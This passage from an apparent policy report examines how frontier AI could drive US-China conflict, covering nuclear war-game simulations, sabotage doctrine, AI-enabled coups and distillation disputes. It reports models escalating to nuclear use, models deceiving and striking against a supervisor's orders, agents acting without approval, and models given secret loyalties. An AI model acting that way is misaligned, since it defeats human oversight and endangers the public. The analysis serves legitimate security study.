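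If Washington could direct what a developer's AI agents do, Beijing would be less willing to accept that the company had acted alone in an attack, and would ask why Washington had not prevented it. The legal argument for holding the United States responsible would also be stronger if officials had directed or controlled the operation. A government with full control could also remove restrictions that prevent accidents, such as a supplier's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons.

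These arguments concern different parts of a company's business. A company might suddenly withdraw the service it provides to the military, but a government can reduce that risk through the contract and by running the model on its own machines. Neither measure requires officials to direct the company's research agents or its commercial work. If that work stays separate, the claim that a stray agent belongs to a private company remains partly true.

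Separation is harder when the same staff work on both sides, or when an agent from the developer's research division could pass useful data to its defence customers. Separation also requires the government to accept that a supplier may refuse some work before signing a contract. The attempt to exclude Anthropic from the whole defence supply chain signals that the government does not accept this. It makes open refusal expensive, which gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about their objections.

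### Whether a model's advice favours escalation

Even if armed forces controlled their suppliers perfectly, the models could still give them bad advice. The best-known evidence of this risk is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

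On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, which is the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

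The rates for each model are lower, since a game counts towards the 95 per cent if only one side used a nuclear weapon.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne had programmed the game to simulate accidents by replacing some nuclear actions with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game replaced a lesser escalation it had chosen. Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice.

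GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules of the game explain some of this behaviour. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a side that gained enough territory won. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. Heavy fighting did reduce both sides' forces, but unlike a president, a model had no cities or citizens to lose. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win under these rules might have escalated too, but Payne did not run a human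 comparison group.

### Earlier simulations and a contrary result

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each run eight invented countries for 14 turns. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack and a third with no conflict. All five models escalated, even in the neutral scenario. They chose violent or nuclear actions less often than peaceful ones, but sometimes chose them suddenly. Those models are now several generations old, so the experiment is useful mainly as history.

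Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, and *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that they ran 14,400 simulations. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, models engaged in catastrophic behaviour and deception without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the risk. These results are worrying for anyone who plans to give an agent control of weapons, but less relevant to a model that can only advise.

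*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reached a more reassuring result. It asked eight models to recommend a response in 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. It varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

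GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. An average game had nearly 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in about 47 per cent of games.

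The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure of repeated play and from rules that rewarded escalation. Real crises also involve repeated decisions, so the low figure for single answers is only limited reassurance. But real leaders can negotiate, ask for more information or consult allies, which the multiple-choice questions did not allow.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A president's staff could therefore receive contradictory advice by asking the same question twice. If they noticed, they might trust the model less, which would probably be safer.

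### From simulated play to advised leaders

None of these experiments tested how human leaders respond to a model's advice. Payne acknowledges that his scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that militaries already use the models to advise human strategists and that he expects this use to grow. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether a model's tendencies change people's decisions.

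Most of the experiments also lack a human baseline. As an exception, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. This suggests that bad game design does not fully explain the concern about aggressive models, although this game had no nuclear options and the models tested are now old.

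Even an aggressive adviser might have little effect. In the earlier illustration, a leader without a model answers an attack with force 5 per cent of the time. If a model recommended force in 20 per cent of cases, regardless of what the leader already preferred, and changed the minds of one in ten leaders who disagreed with it, it would persuade some to use force and dissuade others. The rate would rise to 6.5 per cent, and the expected frequency of conflict would go from one every 133 years to one every 103.

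If leaders who favoured force were easier to dissuade, and half of them changed their minds when the model advised restraint, the rate would fall slightly, to 4.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why knowing the share of aggressive recommendations is not enough to answer the question. Researchers would also have to measure how often advice moves leaders towards force and how often it moves them towards restraint.

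The advice may also reflect the leader's own views. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use significantly more often. The increase was largest for DeepSeek's model, at 8.3 percentage points. An official who already feared losing a war might describe the crisis to a model in similar terms, then take its answer as independent support for a nuclear threat.

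## Exclusive capabilities and the incentive to attack first

A frontier model could also lead to conflict without entering anyone's network or advising a commander. If a government believes a rival's developers are close to building a model that would leave its own country permanently weaker, it may want to attack before they finish. This attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a state attacks pre-emptively when it expects to be attacked within hours or days.

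Satellites can show a foreign government how many data centres a developer is building, but not which models run inside them. Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than the power of AI itself. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous period is before developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people, because each government still has to guess how far its rivals have got.

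Rivals' fear depends on how large they believe a developer's lead is, which may differ from its actual lead. They won't fear a large lead they don't suspect, but a developer with a small lead may alarm a rival state's defence ministry if it often boasts.

### When attacking early pays

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how two sensible governments can still end up fighting. If one side is about to become much stronger, it may be unable to credibly promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more. Robert Powell later showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several other explanations of war.

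Suppose a leader and a rival dispute something worth 1 to each. The rival would win a war today with probability p, and a war after the leader's breakthrough with a lower probability, p′. Their combined costs of war, as a share of the value in dispute, are c.

If the rival attacks now, it can expect p minus its own costs. If it waits, the most that the leader would ever concede is p′ plus the leader's costs, because the leader would rather fight than give up more. Attacking therefore pays if

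p − rival's costs > p′ + leader's costs

which is the same as

p − p′ > c

In words, the rival's chance of winning has to fall by more than the combined cost of the war. If the rival thinks the breakthrough has only a probability q of happening, the expected fall is smaller, and attacking pays if

q(p − p′) > c

The table works this through for p = 0.5, p′ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, with the costs shared equally.

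| | Breakthrough certain (q = 1) | Breakthrough as likely as not (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall, q(p − p′) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Combined cost, c | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Value of attacking now | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Best the rival can expect from waiting | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Better choice for the rival | Attack | Wait |

Attacking becomes the rival's better option when q rises above 0.75. If a developer's announcements raised the rival's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, the rival would therefore do better to attack, even if the developer's model had not improved.

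The condition assumes that the leader will later offer the most generous terms it can accept. A rival that expects harsher terms might attack over a smaller shift in power. But the leader might prevent an attack by giving the rival something valuable before the breakthrough, or by accepting limits that it could not easily escape afterwards.

### Why high war costs point to sabotage

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could cause losses far greater than 0.3. A rival with an even chance of winning today can lose at most 0.5 by waiting. If the combined losses from war are greater than 0.5, war is not worthwhile, however certain the rival is about the breakthrough.

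The rival would still be afraid and would have reason to look for a less damaging option. Suppose it believes that the breakthrough has a 50 per cent chance of happening and that sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. With the same p and p′, the expected gain from sabotage is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. If the operation itself sets the rival back 0.02 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 1, its expected loss is 0.07, so sabotage is worthwhile. If the chance of nuclear war is 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 0.12, which exceeds the gain.

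These numbers are invented, but they show how a government that would never choose a nuclear war could start one by slightly underestimating the risks of sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will turn to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

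They worry about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A developer might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

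The first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI might gain a "strategic monopoly", with power over every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Its AI might find rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an effective missile shield. A lesser breakthrough, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence in place but still let one state subdue others. Rivals would be in danger whether the leading state kept control of its AI or lost it.

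Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no major power would wait for this to happen. Each would disable a threatening project and expect the others to do the same, so none would dare to openly bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

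They suggest that states could escalate through these steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages and hacking its staff's devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, corrupting its training or making its chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, or attacking a data centre's cooling or power by computer |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the power plant that serves it |
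| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A state could not easily protect a project against all of this. It cannot defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished.

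For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of that kind in 2024. They argue that China would see the project's compound from space and would respond while the United States was still preparing to dominate it. They also reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one.

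"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would have to work to keep MAIM stable. They would have to make clear which acts would lead to which responses, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would prepare better cyberweapons to avoid having to use missiles, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would also keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

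Other measures are meant to protect ordinary AI services. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and might one day let AI inspectors check a site and report only whether it follows the rules. They could agree to install joint off-switches. They could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

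Nuclear history offers some support for the claim that leaders would consider such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States decided against attacking, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

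### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Attackers may find it relatively easy to get into a developer's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cites RAND's finding that developers are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

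Stopping a project is harder than entering its network. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A developer may recover faster than Iran did, because it can restart training from a saved copy of the model unless the sabotage has also corrupted that copy. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 critique of MAIM *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also gives the doubtful effect of cyberattacks as a reason preventive action may not happen.

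Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in another chapter that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. The attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage, and physically crippling the industry would take far more than a few small strikes. China would then have to choose between a secret operation that might cause a short delay and an open one that could start a war.

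A rival that can break into a developer's network can copy the model instead of sabotaging it. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive research and then putting the results to better use. A follower has less reason to attack, because sabotage would destroy what it hopes to steal and because theft keeps p′ close to p in the condition. That could change if models improved so quickly that a stolen copy was soon worthless, or if China lacked the chips to run it.

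### Whether anyone could see the threshold

To deter a rival, a state has to say what it will not tolerate and be able to detect when the rival does it. Seismometers can detect nuclear tests, and satellites can detect missile launches. An intelligence recursion may be harder to detect, because it might begin when a developer lets its agents run one more kind of experiment without approval, in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

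Hendrycks and colleagues say that technology alone cannot solve open-ended problems such as defining thresholds. They expect espionage and inspections to help. Brundage doubts that external signs could distinguish authorised from unauthorised use of computing power, though he thinks a combination of special hardware and software might. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, add that the same AI systems often have both civilian and military uses, so inspections thorough enough to distinguish those uses might also reveal the inspected side's commercial and military secrets.

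A vague threshold could lead to attacks on harmless projects. But Mueller warns that an opponent can safely approach a precise red line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. If the line is "no AI research without human approval", a developer could comply by having one employee approve thousands of experiments a day. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

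Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed makes this better or worse. Kreps argues that a fast transition could be safer because it would shorten the period of guesswork, if governments could track one another's progress through published evaluations and the size of data centres. Brundage thinks competition will make developers careless and could change the balance of power so quickly that a government feels it must strike on incomplete information. Much of the disagreement is about openness. Kreps's argument fails if developers race in secret, and they have the most reason to hide their most valuable research results.

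### Whether threats would stay limited

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both deterrence and covert sabotage, which are hard to combine. MAIM depends on every state knowing that the others are ready to sabotage its projects. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend attacks that leave few signs, and note that training runs fail unpredictably anyway, which gives a saboteur cover. A government that doesn't detect an attack learns nothing from it about its rival's resolve, and a developer whose training run fails because of an ordinary bug might suspect Chinese sabotage.

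Accidents by AI agents make this worse. If OpenAI's agents had taken private code from a Chinese developer instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have had good reason to think that Washington was preparing to sabotage Chinese AI. The more widely governments believe in MAIM, the more likely they are to interpret an accident this way.

Retaliation may also be hard to keep in proportion. The obvious response to an attack on a country's AI industry is to attack the aggressor's own. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, because its rival would lose more. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something more valuable than its rival's AI projects, which would move both countries towards the broader hostilities at the top of the ladder.

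Mueller's advice on fortification is also nearly the opposite of that given by Hendrycks and colleagues. He wants the leading state to reduce the weaknesses that invite attack, while they want states to stay vulnerable so that nobody feels able to bid for dominance. Both have a point, because a project is harder to sabotage once it is well protected, but the protection takes years to build, and a rival that saw construction begin might attack while it still could. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily keep its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large and mostly privately owned.

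*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that covert cyberattacks could also lead a state to enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already been sabotaged. Each side might then expect to win and see little reason to compromise.

### The case against preventive war

In a 2025 chapter, Fearon, an expert on the causes of war, doubts that AI would justify a war. He starts with North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with South Korea's, America's or China's. None of them could safely invade it, because it has nuclear weapons. He argues that a country with the world's best AI would face the same obstacle against a nuclear-armed rival. It might have better drones and a much richer economy, but the rival could still destroy its cities.

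To escape that threat, the leader would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop the rest from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. The rival could add decoys, move weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences improved, it could deliver bombs by underwater vehicle or even smuggle them into the leader's territory. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

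If Fearon is right, the rival's chance of protecting its most vital interests would barely change, so p − p′ would be small. AGI might matter more in a conflict over a territory such as Taiwan, and Fearon accepts that it could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. But a country has less at stake when it could lose a territory than when it could lose its independence, so the damage from the same war would be larger relative to what was in dispute.

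Mueller adds that fear alone would not cause a war, because leaders would also have to decide that attacking was a good idea. Large wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the losses would be so obvious. He is more worried about small or secret attacks, which seem to risk little but can escalate. This agrees with the calculation above, in which sabotage sometimes benefits the attacker but open war does not.

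The first of two serious objections is that Fearon may be wrong about superintelligence. He gives limits that he thinks even the cleverest machine could not escape, such as the laws of physics and the impossibility of predicting a coin toss without the necessary information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people who speculate about superintelligence may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government no reason to expect any particular weapon, and an attack would bring known harms.

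The other objection is that leaders may not believe Fearon even if he is right. Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Mueller himself gives the example of Japan, whose leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power.

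In ordinary times, policymakers' doubts about superintelligence would probably help prevent a war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many of them will dismiss it as science fiction, and describes it as hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. The paper argues that this would change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. A crisis over Taiwan could be more dangerous still. Fearon accepts that in such a crisis, each side's fear that the other would strike first could cause a war even if neither had planned one.

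### What a foreign power hears from developers

Some of the fear comes from what Americans have said in public. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, urged the United States to build a "healthy lead" over China and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. That October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, and limit its adversaries' access to chips. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

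Aschenbrenner and Amodei presented a lead as a way to make AI safer. A Chinese official could believe they were sincere and still be alarmed, because both proposals would have China accept terms set by a stronger side. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Aschenbrenner also seemed to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence.

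OpenAI has itself described the military implications. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress in detecting submarines, before the last of 12 new American missile submarines first went to sea. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say the possibility of decisive advantage needs more research.

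Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders who were deeply uncertain about what AI could do, and they want developers to give governments better information. If OpenAI gave that information only to the US government, China would know that American officials had learned something important about AI's military potential without knowing what it was, and could easily assume the worst.

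Secrecy about internal models adds to the problem. A developer that keeps a model to itself for six months may only be testing it for safety, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from secret military work. Publishing the model's abilities would remove some uncertainty, but it could also increase a rival's fear if those abilities were greater than the rival had thought.

### Small groups with sole access

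A foreign government may also worry about who controls the most capable model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examines how someone could use that control to seize power within a country. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a company's leaders, a head of state or a few military officers might no longer need them.

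Their analysis describes several ways this could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into a model that appears to serve everybody, perhaps even into systems that train later models. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model that is extremely good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. A small group might combine these methods, for example by using its exclusive access to hide loyalties in a model that the army then adopts.

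The third route is an extreme form of the privileged access that a few people already have. The more capable the model, the more everyone else has to rely on those people's intentions, even if no developer is planning a coup.

A rival power could interpret such a situation in opposite ways. If Chinese officials thought a small group might soon control the American government, they would have less reason to trust the current president's promises, because the next person in charge might not keep them. That would strengthen the case for acting early. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI developed by a private laboratory. If the company and the state were at odds, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have been, the breakthrough might add less to American power, and p′ would stay higher.

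### Races in simulated games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Teams represent governments and AI companies and decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate. Facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games run over four years.

In the games, races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements emerged repeatedly but were often fragile, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. Cybersecurity also came up repeatedly, which fits the argument that a lead may not last if rivals can steal the technology behind it. Unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

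The lessons can help planners find problems they might otherwise miss, but they come from facilitators' experience, not a controlled experiment. The number of games also doesn't show how likely a preventive attack would be. World-changing AI is a serious possibility in the game from the start, so players would probably consider the breakthrough much more likely than a real politburo or cabinet does.

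### What China's leaders appear to believe

The incentive to attack depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, and public evidence does not suggest that they expect to lose everything to an American superintelligence. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reported that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were racing the United States to superintelligence. It also reported less secrecy and weaker technology controls than during the nuclear arms race. It quotes the China AI scholar Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

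China's policy suggests the same. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should use AI, which would suit a country that hopes to benefit from research done elsewhere. American policy has been less consistent than American rhetoric. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

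These are indirect signs, and a government that feared an American breakthrough might say nothing about it in public. China could also hide a programme. Still, if Chinese leaders see a 10 per cent chance of a decisive American breakthrough and expect it to cut their chance of prevailing by 40 percentage points, the expected fall is only 4 points. War would then not be worth starting even if the two sides' combined losses were only 5 per cent of the value of what they disputed.

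That estimate could rise quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that American talk of a race could convince China that it has to join one. American officials could then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right, and would have their own reasons to consider sabotage.

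## How host states are drawn in through access rules and data centres

A rival that fears falling behind can also try to learn from the leader's models. During 2026 American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of doing this on an enormous scale, and the dispute extended to those companies' offices in Singapore. In March Iran attacked American data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Singapore, Bahrain and the UAE had not started a dispute over AI, but each hosted offices or data centres that a larger state wanted to control or destroy.

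### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a rival's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This is much quicker and cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

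Anthropic explained these accusations better than its earlier one about Chinese espionage. It said it had traced accounts through network addresses and request records, and that some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders still could not check the records.

Anthropic presented distillation as a security problem. It argued that a copied model would probably lack the original's safeguards, and that foreign armed forces and intelligence services could then use it. It also argued that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports by letting Chinese developers catch up. But it acknowledged that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) described a debate over when distillation is theft and when it is standard industry practice.

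### The June access suspension

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

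The department's letter did not detail its national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department about jailbreaks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again to protect critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

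Foreign customers lost access to the models for almost three weeks because of a letter that arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. American organisations got Mythos back first. A government whose hospitals or banks relied on these models would have learned that Washington could cut off access without consulting it, even if it was an American ally.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Washington would therefore find it harder to persuade Beijing that the US government has little power over companies whose AI agents act in unintended ways.

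### Moonshot and the threat of sanctions

In July US officials accused Moonshot of distilling its new Kimi K3 model from Fable 5, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of possible sanctions. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese firms had illegally gained access to advanced American chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June and then withdrawn it for almost three weeks, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly. MiniMax switched targets within a day, which suggests that such speed was possible.

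Beijing considered retaliating by limiting foreign users' access to Chinese models. This would have affected many American companies, as Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of their usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. But Beijing cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, for example, could have kept using its copy of GLM 5.2, which had helped it analyse the July attack. A limit would mainly affect later models, including any that victims of future attacks might need.

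American officials and companies also disagreed with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied that leading American developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". Chinese officials would probably suspect a commercial motive too, given that a White House adviser did.

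### The September advisory and China's reply

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also accused six China-based companies of distilling US companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government likely knew about it. This is a weaker charge than saying that Beijing directed it. Under the rules on state responsibility, officials' knowledge of a company's conduct would not by itself make China responsible for it.

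The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and the mistake does not refute the general charge. But a Chinese official could use the mistake to dismiss the advisory.

The agencies advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspected of distillation, to make the copied data less useful. This comes close to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend as a deterrent. A Chinese developer whose training run failed might blame altered answers, and could cite a US government document that encouraged the practice. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without being told.

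China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Chinese side has a reasonable case. American developers have themselves trained models on pirated books and on web articles they took without permission. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used a Moonshot model among others to generate early training data. Some Chinese developers bought records of other people's conversations with American models, and it is hard to call this theft when those people had used legitimate accounts. Chinese developers also release many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed.

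The fraudulent accounts are the weakest part of China's case, because people who use false identities to get into a service that has barred them are not simply learning from a model that its developer gives away. Companies and courts normally deal with breaches of terms of service, but this one became a dispute between states because both governments regard frontier models as strategic assets.

### Escalation or ordinary trade conflict

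The dispute grew from one company's complaint in February to involve the Treasury, three American security agencies and the Chinese government by September. In July the consultant Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could wreck both a planned dialogue on AI and the meeting between Trump and Xi on September 24. The meeting took place anyway, and the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue. Shortly before the meeting, Tom's Hardware reported that efforts to pass sanctions legislation had produced nothing official.

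This looks much more like an ordinary trade conflict than a step towards war. The governments made accusations and threatened economic penalties, as they had for years over chips, and both kept negotiating. The episode also counts against the assumption that AI's importance will make disputes over it harder to contain than others.

Trade restrictions have contributed to war when the target could not do without what it had lost. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders decided to attack before their navy ran out of fuel. China is in a far stronger position because its companies can train their own capable models. It would be closer to Japan's position if its progress depended on American models as heavily as the three agencies claim.

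American developers have good reasons to protect their models, but if the agencies are right, stopping distillation could increase a rival's incentive for sabotage. In the earlier illustration, a rival expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 after an American breakthrough. Sabotage had an expected benefit of 0.1 for the rival and an expected loss of 0.07. Suppose distillation would let the rival recover most of the lost ground, so that its chance of winning fell only to 0.4. The expected benefit of sabotage would then be 0.025, less than the expected loss. Stopping distillation would restore the original incentive. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be small if Chinese developers could soon catch up by other means.

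### Singapore and the limits of country-based rules

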